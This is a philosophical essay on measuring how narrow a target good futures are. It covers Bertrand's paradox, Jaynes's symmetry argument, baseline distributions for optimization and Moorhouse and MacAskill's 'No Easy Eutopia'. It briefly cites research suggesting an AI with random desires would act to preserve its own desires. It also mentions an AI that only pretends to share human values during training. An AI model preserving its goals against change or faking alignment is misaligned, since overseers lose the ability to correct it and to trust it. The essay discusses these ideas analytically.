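If a set has measure zero, independent draws from the same distribution will, with probability 1, never land in it, however long they continue. Measure zero also holds under more changes of measure than a finite number of bits does. "A side of exactly half a foot" has measure zero whether we spread the sides, the areas or the volumes evenly, but a perfect machine set to cut half-foot cubes would produce that size every time. If utilities can be any real numbers, one exact utility function has measure zero under any smooth spread over the possibilities, whether it belongs to a human or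 a paperclip maximiser, so measure zero doesn't distinguish good goals from bad ones.

### Jaynes's appeal to symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought Bertrand's question had a single right answer. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pictures someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argues that if the question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on any of these details. He proposes applying indifference to problems that leave us in the same state of knowledge, rather than to events that seem equally possible.

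He applies the three requirements in turn:

1. **Rotation.** The observer's direction makes no difference, so the distribution of midpoints can depend only on their distance from the centre.
2. **Scale.** Straws that cross a smaller circle inside the first must form the same pattern relative to that circle. The probability that a midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius must then be x^q, for some positive number q.
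3. **Translation.** A straw can cross two overlapping circles of equal size, and the pattern must be the same for both. This holds only if q = 1.

A chord is long if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the center, so its probability of being long is (1/2)^q, and the target is q bits narrow. The second requirement therefore leaves every positive number of bits open. It does rule out 1/3, because chords with evenly spread ends that are long a third of the time on one circle are long about 48% of the time on a circle half the size inside it. The third requirement rules out 1/4, which corresponds to q = 2, and leaves 1/2.

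Jaynes and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction. He did not think pure reasoning could guarantee this match, since a precise enough machine could produce any distribution. But any other distribution would have to differ from one circle to the next, and a person who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce those differences.

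Shackel objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. Bertrand asked only about chords of a circle. Jaynes's straws add the assumption that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses the chord on the same line in every other circle.

Drory supports the objection with mathematics and an experiment. He shows that rotation, scale and translation symmetry can give any of Bertrand's three answers, because what these symmetries require depends on how one selects a chord. In one procedure, he stood a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. Two circles can share such a stick only if both pass through the point where it stands, so translating the circle here means swinging it round that point. This version of translation requires every angle to be equally likely, which gives 1/3. Of 700 drops, 363 fell across the circle and 123 of those made long chords, a proportion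 of 0.339.

The two experiments don't conflict. Symmetry can give correct predictions about a known procedure, as Jaynes showed, but we can't use it to determine which procedure we are dealing with. Some philosophers therefore say that Bertrand asked several questions at once, each with its own answer. Van Fraassen replies, in a passage Shackel quotes, that this abandons the principle of indifference, whose purpose was to supply the distribution when nobody had specified one.

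Another idea is to be indifferent between the procedures and average over them. Shackel argues that this requires a measure on the set of measures, and that there is no natural choice for that measure either, so the paradox returns one level up. Sassoli de Bianchi shows in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) that the regress stops if we first decide which intervals count as equal. Any way of averaging that treats those intervals alike then gives the uniform distribution. In the room with ten switches, any average that treats the 1,024 states alike gives 3 bits, and any average that treats "acceptable" and "not acceptable" alike gives 1 bit. But he also proves that no probability measure can stay the same both when we rearrange equal intervals and when we stretch or shrink them at will. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), a companion paper, states that indifference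 cannot supply a notion of size by itself.

Shackel's own solution, in his 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*, is to restrict the cases in which the principle applies. Michael Huemer also restricts them, but in a different way. Norton goes further and denies that a probability can represent complete ignorance. In his view, someone who knew nothing about the two coins should give "one head" the same support as each of the two more detailed results that make it up. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of "one head" must be the sum of the probabilities of those two results. A target's width in bits would therefore be undefined for that person, since it is calculated from a probability.

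### Symmetries among futures and goals

Jaynes's method can compare long chords with short ones because two of his symmetries can turn one into the other. The same straw may make a long chord on one circle and a short chord on a neighbouring circle. Rotation never turns a long chord into a short one, and *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that rotational symmetry alone allows any answer from 0 to 1.

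Rotating the whole solar system, or moving it a light year, leaves a good future good and a bad future bad, so the familiar symmetries of space can't be used to compare the sizes of the sets of good and bad futures. A more useful symmetry would have to swap good futures with bad ones while leaving the process that produces them unchanged. Swapping any arrangement of atoms with any other would meet the first condition but not the second, because a world with car factories is not equally likely to produce a car and a heap of the same atoms.

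There is a more promising candidate for a measure over goals. Suppose an AI wants the room to be in one particular state, and relabelling the states would not change our beliefs about the AI. Each state is then equally likely to be its favourite, and the probability that its favourite is acceptable is 1/8. With the 15-position dial added, the same reasoning gives 1/64. The symmetry is exact in both cases, but it depends on a list of outcomes that somebody drew up beforehand.

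In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studies what an AI with randomly selected desires would do, so he had to choose a probability distribution over desires. He finds that such an AI would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its own desires. Gallow has said that he used the most natural distribution he could think of and that this choice is the obvious place to object. He asks anyone who objects to say which distribution would be better. It is fair to ask this of people who claim that most desires lead to seeking power, since their claim also needs a distribution.

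Jaynes himself admitted that some problems may have too many symmetries for any distribution to respect them all. He suspected this was true of a problem in which a mixture is at least half wine and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The probability is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is spread evenly, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is. The question of what a future AI will want leaves far more open, including what counts as one goal, how finely to divide outcomes and which quantities to describe them with. A distribution that had to stay the same under every such change would face the same obstacle.

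Even if symmetry gave a unique answer, Jaynes's argument would let it predict real events only if whoever produces them lacks the skill to control the outcome. The straw-thrower in his example could barely hit the circle, but AI developers choose their training data, test the results and train again when they dislike what they find. Their control may still be poor, but we can't tell how poor from the symmetries of a list of goals, because that depends on facts about training.

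## Which distribution stands for the world without optimization?

Yudkowsky's score for an outcome depends on how probable such a good outcome would be in a world without optimization. Several quite different distributions fit that description. In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), the alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses one of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. Suppose the city has 4,096 equal blocks, one of which is the airport. Suppose also that the car passes six junctions, that it can go left, right or straight on at each, and that only one of the 729 possible sequences gets the visitor there in time. With some invented probabilities for the other cases, the candidates compare like this:

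| Reference distribution | Probability of reaching the airport in time | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all states: the visitor could be in any block | 1/4,096 | 12.00 |
| Agent acting at random: the friend picks each turn by chance | 1/729 | 9.51 |
| Agent removed: no friend, and the visitor looks for a taxi | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Default action: the friend stays parked with the visitor in the car | 0 | Infinite |
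| World as people already steer it: a typical local driver takes the wheel | 15/16 | 0.09 |

### What each candidate assumes

**Equal weight on all states** needs only a list of states, but the answer then depends on which states the list's author chose to include. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and many others that each break them in a different way. If the list has 2^50 outcomes, a system whose goal is for the laws of physics to hold scores 50 bits for doing nothing.

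Equal weights can also make coincidences look too surprising. Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that, under certain circumstances, the best solutions to a problem tend to have short descriptions. Coincidences among best solutions are therefore more likely than a purely random model implies.

**Removing the agent** works well in a simple case from the same comment thread. Somebody builds a robot to tidy a room and believes the room would otherwise have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. But if a second robot is ready to do the job should the first one fail, removing either robot alone leaves the room tidy, so each scores about zero, although together they score 11 bits. The method has a worse problem when the target is a good future for humanity. Removing human beings leaves nobody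 for the future to be good for, so the target becomes infinitely narrow.

**An agent acting at random** chooses from a list of actions, and the results again depend on how finely that list divides them. A driver who chooses randomly at each junction has a 1 in 729 chance of reaching the airport, but one who moves the steering wheel randomly ten times a second will probably crash before the first junction. Acting at random also differs from having a random goal, which an agent might pursue with great skill.

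A default action usually means doing nothing, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also allows the default to describe our beliefs before anyone acts. These two defaults can differ greatly. A fire crew that saves a house from an approaching bushfire has achieved a lot compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but nothing compared with the earlier state, when the house was already standing. It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. For a pilot, it could mean letting go of the controls, leaving the autopilot on or holding the current heading.

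One reader of *Meaning and Agency* judges a friend's competence against **the world as people already steer it**. The reader imagines what a "typical" person would do in the same situation and measures the difference. This is a sensible way to compare people, but it hides any ability that nearly all of them share. It also assumes that people will keep steering, which may change if AIs become much more capable than humans.

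### Is a target still small if something is sure to hit it?

None of these distributions describes the visitor's own beliefs. If the visitor trusts the friend and sees a 99% chance of reaching the airport in time, that target is only 0.01 bits narrow under the visitor's beliefs.

If a target's size is its probability, a target that an optimiser reliably hits isn't small. The better the optimiser, the larger its target, and a perfect optimiser's target has probability 1. This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks of an optimiser as something that reliably hits a small target.

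An obvious reply is to judge smallness on the supposition that no optimiser is present. This is straightforward as long as we're unsure whether there is one. Suppose a target has a probability of 1/1,024 without an optimiser and 0.99 with one. The overall narrowness depends on how likely we think it is that an optimiser exists:

| Probability that an optimiser is present | Overall probability of the target | Bits |
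|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.0109 | 6.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.4955 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.9900 | 0.01 |

In the middle two rows, we can recover the 10 bits by considering only the cases with no optimiser. The last row has no such cases, so the ordinary formula for conditional probability gives zero divided by zero. We therefore have to imagine a world different from the one we believe in, and there are many to choose from.

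Sometimes the baseline distribution is easy to choose. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* describes climbing a hill, expecting a natural forest, and finding a grid of suburban houses. In this case, what the walker expected beforehand works well as the baseline.

The airport example is harder because, as Demski points out, the visitor doesn't believe the random-turn baseline. The visitor can't predict any of the friend's turns and gives each possible turn the same probability, but still expects the turns to fit the street plan, whatever it is, and lead to the airport. The baseline keeps these probabilities but removes the connection between the turns and the streets.

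Doing this in general would require knowing which connections exist because of the agent. Demski suspects that a written procedure would need an "agency detector" to find the agent before deleting it. If so, we can use Yudkowsky's measure to check something we already suspect is an agent, but not to find one.

For the future as a whole, it's not clear which optimizers to remove. A world without optimization could be one without advanced AI, one without people, or one in which natural selection never started. The last has no life, so measured against it, almost any future with life would count as a narrow target.

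### Tacos, buttons and the default distribution

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued at length about whether the baseline can be justified. One noted that it's easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we count all possible states equally, however, a person who ends up with a taco scores the same in both places.

The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by your standards and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but if you weight all possible states equally, pressing the first scores vastly more bits of optimization.

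A different baseline would help with both examples. If the agent presses a button at random, each result has a probability of 1/2, so the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores zero. If a person has a 1 in 4 chance of ending up with a taco in Berkeley and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance in the desert, getting one scores 2 bits in Berkeley and 20 in the desert.

The commenter anticipated this remedy and objected that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem". We can't say that tacos are a one-in-a-million event in the desert unless we already know how hard it is to get tacos there, which is close to what we hoped to measure.

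Another reader asked whether an optimization algorithm stops being an optimizer if you wrote it yourself and know where it will end up, since its success then doesn't surprise you. Altair replied that the score only requires you to suppose that there is no optimizer, not to believe it. He also distinguished measuring optimization from defining it, just as length measures how much of an object there is but doesn't define what an object is. In Altair's view, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits only measure how much of this has happened.

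The tidying robot supports his reply. The 11 bits come from beliefs about the room without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't reduce the robot's score. If we lowered the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot to 1 in 4,096, the score would rise to 12 bits. A participant in the thread added that we needn't imagine the room without the robot, because we can run a controlled experiment in which we set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in it only once.

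This answer works for rooms, and with enough repetitions we could estimate how often an untended room becomes tidy. But nobody can run the next century repeatedly with and without a particular AI, so the commenter's objection still applies to the futures discussed in arguments about AI risk.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats the agent and its surroundings as a single system, which avoids deleting the agent. Flint calls this an **optimizing system** if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the **basin of attraction**, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

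One of Flint's examples is a team building a house in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The basin contains every arrangement of materials and living builders from which the team can finish the house. If an intruder removes some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. Flint is mainly interested in this robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, whereas Yudkowsky is interested in how improbable the final result is.

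Flint's picture offers a way to resolve the puzzle about known optimisers, because we can measure the target's size among the starting points and its probability as an end point. In the builders' example, the target is a finished house. Finished houses make up a very small share of the arrangements in the basin, but nearly all of those arrangements lead to one.

We still need a measure to say that the target is a small share, and the definition doesn't supply one. Physics has a natural candidate, the volume of a set of exact microscopic states. But under that measure, a closed system can't shrink its set of possible states. As Daniel C explains in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), the laws of physics are reversible, so different exact starting states must lead to different exact end states.

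Only part of a system can be funnelled in this way, while the rest absorbs the difference, for example as waste heat. A finished house is a small target if we count the positions of the beams and ignore the motion of the air molecules the builders warmed. Flint's definition allows for this by referring to the configuration of "some part of the universe", but someone has to choose which part.

The size of the basin is also easy to misjudge. Flint gives a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, and writes that the program will recover if somebody overwrites its current estimate with any other number. With the step size in the code, it does recover from 10. But −1 leads it to minus the square root of two, and 100 makes it overshoot by more and more at each step. If we assumed the basin contained every number, we would overestimate both the program's reliability and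 how narrow its target is relative to the basin.

Flint treats life on Earth as an optimizing system too, and describes an existential catastrophe as a disturbance that pushes it over the rim of its basin. On this view, the danger from a new technology depends on how close we are to the rim and how hard the technology pushes. We can't infer either from the small share of good arrangements among all arrangements.

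### Selection and control

A baseline is easier to find when the alternatives really exist. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski divides optimization into two kinds on roughly these lines. In **selection**, a process can try out the options directly and see how good each one is. Natural selection does this with organisms, and many computer programs do it with candidate solutions. In **control**, a process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to steer along a single path, and every other path it might have taken is hypothetical.

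Demski considers the baseline for selection "fairly objective", because we can compare the final choice with a randomly chosen option from the same space. We still have to decide how to choose randomly, but we can often use the search program's built-in rule for generating candidates. For a control process such as a missile's guidance, we have to decide what the missile might have done instead. It could have flown straight, turned at random or never left the launcher, and the measured size of the target depends on which alternative we choose.

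The same system can involve both selection and control. A chess program examines many possible moves inside its model of the game, which is selection. In the real game, it plays moves it can't take back, which is control. Demski warns that confusing the two can amount to confusing a map with the territory, because the search can only find moves that are good according to the model.

Training a neural network is much closer to selection than the future of civilisation is. Developers can repeat a training run from different random starting points and see how often a behaviour appears, but civilisation has only one history. The sampled networks exist, while the alternative futures are only imagined, so anyone who infers the share of bad futures from the share of bad networks needs a separate reason to think the two are similar.

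### Does the number describe the world or the observer?

Some participants in the taco debate disliked the idea that optimization could depend on anyone's beliefs. The commenter who gave the taco example compared this to a known problem in thermodynamics. If entropy measures our uncertainty, an ice cube seems to melt because we become less certain of its state, when the melting should explain our uncertainty.

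The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes optimization as a way of viewing a process that is useful when the result is easier to predict from a target than from the individual steps. If you play chess against Magnus Carlsen, it is much easier to predict that he'll win than to predict his next move. But the path of a ball rolling down a rugged mountain is easier to predict from the individual steps. The ball follows the slope until it gets stuck in a pit, and you'll be wrong if you assume that it steers around pits to reach the bottom.

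The observer chooses the viewpoint, but it doesn't work for every process. It works for Carlsen, who wins, but not for the ball, which gets stuck.

Altair suggested that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can generate a description of a state, might provide a more objective measure. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whoever is looking at it. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) uses a similar idea to define the entropy of an individual physical state without first choosing a probability distribution.

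Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, explains why this is appealing using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. The demon has to record where the molecules came from, so it can continue only while it has free memory. The amount of free memory shouldn't depend on what an outsider believes about it. The demon can make more room by compressing the record if it contains a pattern, but otherwise it has to physically destroy information.

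On this account, beliefs can still make a difference because they are physically stored. An outsider who learns what is in the demon's memory has a second copy of the record and can use it to help clear the demon's memory, so the outsider's knowledge changes how much the two of them can do together.

These are good reasons to treat entropy as a fact about the world, apart from some dependence on the computer used to define program length. But they don't give us an objective baseline for good futures. Altair proposed, as work in progress, that a system is objectively optimized when its complexity falls. A planet of perfectly regular ice has a much shorter description than a planet full of cities, so turning the planet of cities into the planet of ice would count as optimization on this measure. That might be a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help us measure how narrow a set of futures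 is when we chose the set because its futures are good.

The distribution used to calculate a number of bits can come from the world or from an observer. The robot's 11 bits describe something about rooms if we have recorded how often an untended room becomes tidy, but they describe only our guess if we have estimated that frequency without records.

### Credit, detection and forecasting

People may measure the size of a target to give somebody credit for hitting it, to find out whether anything was aiming at it, or to predict whether something will hit it. No single distribution works for all three purposes.

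To credit someone for something, we need to know what would have happened without it. To credit the friend for skill, we should compare them with a typical driver, which gives 0.09 bits. To credit them for the favour to the visitor, we should compare the trip with the visitor looking for a taxi, which gives 1 bit. The starting point matters too. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that somebody who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 deserves more credit than somebody who already had $1,000,000 and did nothing. If the baseline used only final wealth, both would get the same credit.

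To detect an optimiser, we need a baseline distribution that covers the other plausible explanations for an orderly result, including things like craters and crystals that produce order without pursuing it. *Defining optimization*, an online reference page for researchers who study agents, gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a tiny part of the available space when it could otherwise end up almost anywhere. If our baseline gave equal weight to every place the water could be, each capped bottle would look like the work of a powerful optimiser constantly guiding the water.

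Because of the tail-area problem, we also need to know how probable the result would be with an optimiser. Suppose a detective follows a car through the six junctions and it ends up at the airport. A driver who wanted to go there would get there 99% of the time, and a driver who turned randomly would get there once in 729 trips. Compared with random turning, the evidence favours an intended trip to the airport by about 722 to 1. But drivers with other destinations don't turn randomly, and if one in twenty of them passes the airport anyway, the ratio compared with those drivers is only about 20 to 1.

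MacDermott, Fox and colleagues try to make the optimiser's side of this comparison precise in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They define a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal, such as maximising a known utility function. To do this, they adapt a method AI researchers use to infer goals from behaviour. The method assumes as little as possible about how an agent acts beyond its pursuit of the goal.

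Forecasting is the purpose that matters most for claims that an AI will probably miss a small target, and no baseline that leaves out the generating process can provide a forecast. Suppose two drivers have identical cars at the same place in the city. One is taking a passenger to the airport, and the other is driving home with a sleeping passenger. Both face the same 4,096 blocks and 729 sequences of turns, and a typical driver would do equally well in either car, so every baseline in the airport table gives the same number of bits for both. Yet the first passenger will almost certainly reach the airport and the second almost certainly won't, so we can't calculate the forecast from the bits.

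The difference lies in what each driver is trying to do and how good they are at it, which are facts about the generating process. We can predict that Carlsen will win without knowing every detail of that process, because we know that he wants to win and plays far better than his opponent. If somebody had paid him to lose, we would reverse the prediction, even though the number of possible games and the share of them that he wins would be unchanged.

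A baseline gives the right forecast when the process really is a random draw from it, as in a fair lottery. It can mislead when an attempt to steer fails, because the process may still be steered toward some other outcome. A driver who isn't going to the airport, for example, is usually going somewhere else, so their passenger is less likely to reach the airport than one whose driver turns at random at every junction.

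The probability of a good future could be very different from the share of good futures in any list of possible futures. It could be much lower if an AI competently pursues the wrong goal, and much higher if training has given the AI roughly the right goal.

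## How good must an outcome be to count as acceptable?

The size of a target depends on the standard for hitting it as well as on the measure. People who write about the long-term future use at least four standards, which run from loose to strict:

1. Humanity survives.
2. People live well by their own lights.
3. The future achieves most of the value it could have had.
4. The future achieves nearly all of that value.

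Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, includes two imaginary plans that make the difference plain. A cautious plan has a 5% chance of leading to a eutopia (a future close to the best that humanity could achieve), a 90% chance of leading to a comfortable but smaller future called common-sense utopia, and a 5% chance of ending in extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Suppose that people live well in both of the good futures, and that they survive in the dystopia but don't live well there. The chances of meeting each standard are then:

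| Standard | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.95 (0.07 bits) | 0.80 (0.32 bits) |
| People live well by their own lights | 0.95 (0.07 bits) | 0.70 (0.51 bits) |
| Most achievable value, if common-sense utopia has most of it | 0.95 (0.07 bits) | 0.70 (0.51 bits) |
| Most achievable value, if common-sense utopia has little of it | 0.05 (4.32 bits) | 0.70 (0.51 bits) |
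| Nearly all achievable value | 0.05 (4.32 bits) | 0.70 (0.51 bits) |

The probabilities of the futures stay the same down each column, so the change in standard alone reverses which plan looks better.

An outcome can meet a stricter standard and still fail a looser one. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor. A future with no humans but with flourishing successors could therefore be close to the best, even though it fails the first standard as most people would understand it.

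### Fractions of the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures with a best feasible future, which is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%.

The essay measures these percentages on a scale where extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. Any other future has a value of p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A future is therefore mostly great if getting it for certain is at least as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

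This makes 50% a demanding standard. If few futures meet it, then there are many wonderful-sounding futures that we should be willing to give up, even if we were certain to get them, for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. A footnote in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* adds that we might hope for such a gamble and still think taking it is wrong, because it risks other people's lives.

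Forethought's essay specifies its reference distribution, unlike most writing that calls good futures a small target. It weights futures by how likely each would be if humanity survived and people made no serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcomes, whatever those are. The more precise version assumes no more effort than today's. The probabilities, which the essay calls "pseudo-objective", are those of an imaginary observer who knows far more than we do but still can't predict how chaotic processes will turn out. A moral view is "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on this distribution. The essay suggests that this means a probability below 1%, which is more than 6.6 bits.

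This baseline includes most of the ways people already steer the world, such as pursuing wealth, comfort, power and their various causes, so it is much closer to the actual world than to a count of all arrangements of atoms. Calling the target narrow on this baseline means predicting that we'll probably fall short unless people try harder to do what is best.

The 99.99th percentile comes from a different distribution, which covers all futures, including those in which people do try harder. If the two distributions were the same, the best feasible futures would by definition have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, so the target could be at most 13.3 bits narrow. It can be narrower than that only because the baseline excludes the effort that might produce the best futures.

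### What a comfortable future could lack

In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose would probably call this at least mostly great.

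Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it, and begin by surveying how the present fares under existing moral views. Most religions hold that the majority of people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the loss of species, and socialists to extreme inequality. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the suffering of farmed animals cancels most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. They claim that under each of these views a large part of the present's potential value is lost, but not that any of them ranks the present below extinction.

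The survey is good evidence that people can live with what others regard as a grave wrong and not notice it. It is weaker evidence about a rich future, since wealth and better technology might remove many of these wrongs. The essay therefore concentrates on flaws that could persist when everyone has plenty:

- **Scale.** A flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. People in the solar system might never miss the rest, because more people elsewhere wouldn't make their own lives better.
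- **Digital minds.** If people own them as they own software, a huge population might live far worse than it could. If digital minds get full voting rights and soon outnumber humans, they might take control, which would be a disaster for anyone who thinks human values matter specially.
- **Wellbeing.** A civilisation could fill itself with blissful minds that have no friends, knowledge or freedom. This would waste nearly everything if those things matter in themselves. If only experience matters, a civilisation of scholars and artists could be the waste.
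- **Space.** Settling other stars could create an immense number of good lives. On some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, however, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the universe alone.

In several of these cases, the way to prevent what one view considers a catastrophe is itself catastrophic on another view, so there is often no option that is safe on every view. But the target is still large for someone who is content with a wide range of populations, lifestyles and uses of space, even if other people are stricter.

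### Demanding and undemanding moral views

The essay then examines which moral views could be so easily satisfied. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

It would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, as a few cities are far larger than most. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence for a claim about everything a future being could do with a galaxy, although the argument from scale doesn't depend on it.

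Other views put a ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, such a view is still linear in practice. The universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so everything humanity could add covers only a tiny stretch of the curve that relates resources to value, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is fairly low, much depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose we total the goods and the bads separately, cap the goods at 1 and the bads at −1, and then add the results. Suppose also that a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5. Now imagine a civilisation spread over 10^22 stars, with bad things taking up one part in 10^22 of its resources. The goods are worth nearly 1, but the bads take up a whole star's worth of resources and subtract about 0.5. The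 total is therefore below 0.5, and the future isn't mostly great. For comparison, one part in 10^22 of the world's current wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent.

If we instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, the target becomes wide. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change can then make an enormous difference. A million galaxies of misery might exactly cancel several million galaxies of happiness, leaving a total no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would then make the whole future mostly great. They add that this view may favour extinction if nothing limits how bad a future can be, because a small chance of a terrible future would outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

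These are serious objections to one undemanding view. The essay also calls that view "quite a narrow slice of all possible views", but gives no measure of the slice's size. The relevant measure is how much credence each view deserves, not how many demanding views a philosopher can construct. Some readers may find the sudden jump easier to accept than the claim that a flawless Milky Way would be nearly worthless compared with what was possible.

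### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that value might behave like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, which would explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. A world of happy, free clones would then score badly, as would a world of happy, diverse drones. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

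Suppose each factor is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that the maximum value is 1. With one factor, the chance of reaching half the maximum is 0.5. With two, the first factor has to be at least 0.5, and if it equals x, the second has to be at least 0.5/x. Averaging over all values of x gives a chance of 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2, or about 0.15. For N factors and a threshold t, the general formula is

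P(value ≥ t) = 1 − t × [1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(N−1)/(N−1)!], where L = ln(1/t).

| Factors | Chance of at least 50% of the maximum | Chance of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (1.0 bits) | 0.1 (3.3 bits) |
| 2 | 0.15 (2.7 bits) | 0.005 (7.6 bits) |
| 3 | 0.033 (4.9 bits) | 0.00018 (12.4 bits) |
| 5 | 0.00075 (10.4 bits) | 0.0000001 (23.3 bits) |

With five factors, raising the standard from 50% to 90% narrows the target by about 13 bits, more than the 10.4 bits it takes to reach 50%.

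The width of the target also depends on which future counts as "best". The table measures value against a perfect score of 1, but a best feasible future is only at the 99.99th percentile, which has a value of 0.64 in the five-factor model. The chance of reaching half of that value is 0.0062, or 7.3 bits. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile when they work through this model, which has a value of about 0.48. The chance of reaching half of that is 0.016, or 6.0 bits. By their 1% test, the target is narrow if "best" means the 99.99th percentile, but not if it means the 99.9th.

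The even spread from 0 to 1 is also only a convenience. It makes the average score on each factor 0.5, which is low for a civilisation that has survived and grown rich, if wealth helps with that factor. Suppose instead that each of the five factors is either right or wrong, and that one wrong factor ruins the outcome. If each has a 0.9 chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.59, and the target is 0.76 bits narrow. If each has a 0.5 chance, the target is 5 bits narrow. At 0.9 each, it would take 66 factors to make the target 10 bits narrow.

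The factors may also be correlated, since a society that thinks carefully about digital minds may also think carefully about population and space. If all five were right or wrong together, the 5 bits would fall to 1.

How much value each mistake removes can matter even more. Suppose each wrong factor removes a fifth of the remaining value rather than all of it. Three mistakes then leave 51%, so the future is mostly great unless at least four of the five factors go wrong. If each factor is as likely to be wrong as right, the chance of success is 26/32, so the target is 0.3 bits narrow. If value is instead the average of five evenly spread factors rather than their product, the chance of reaching half the maximum is exactly 0.5.

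The main evidence for multiplying is by analogy. Personal wealth is distributed roughly as if it were a product of many factors. The essay also describes a person whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggests that this person's wellbeing may be closer to an average life's than to the best lives'. If such a life is still more than half as good as the best ones, then the pain or depression is a factor above 0.5, and several factors of that size don't make a target very narrow. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative result.

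### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky's position in *Value is Fragile* is close to treating value as a product, several of whose factors could reduce the total to zero. Besides the mind that never gets bored, he imagines one that wants the feeling of making a discovery or finding a perfect lover but doesn't care whether the discovery or the lover is real. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He accepts that some errors would leave some value intact, and claims only that more than one kind of error could destroy all of it on its own.

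Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions how fragile human values are in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She suggests that Yudkowsky's examples resemble the mistakes of a writer who spends an hour listing human values from memory. A hundred people working for a hundred years might produce a far better list. A machine that learned from many examples of human flourishing might do better still, and would make different kinds of errors. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that you could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators that have learned from photographs almost never do.

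In the product model, getting each of five factors 95% right leaves 77% of the value, whereas setting one to zero leaves nothing. Grace's argument gets weaker as the number of factors grows, because fourteen factors at 95% leave less than half the value. Grace acknowledges that the argument would also fail for an AI that only pretended to share our values during training, since its real values could be almost anything.

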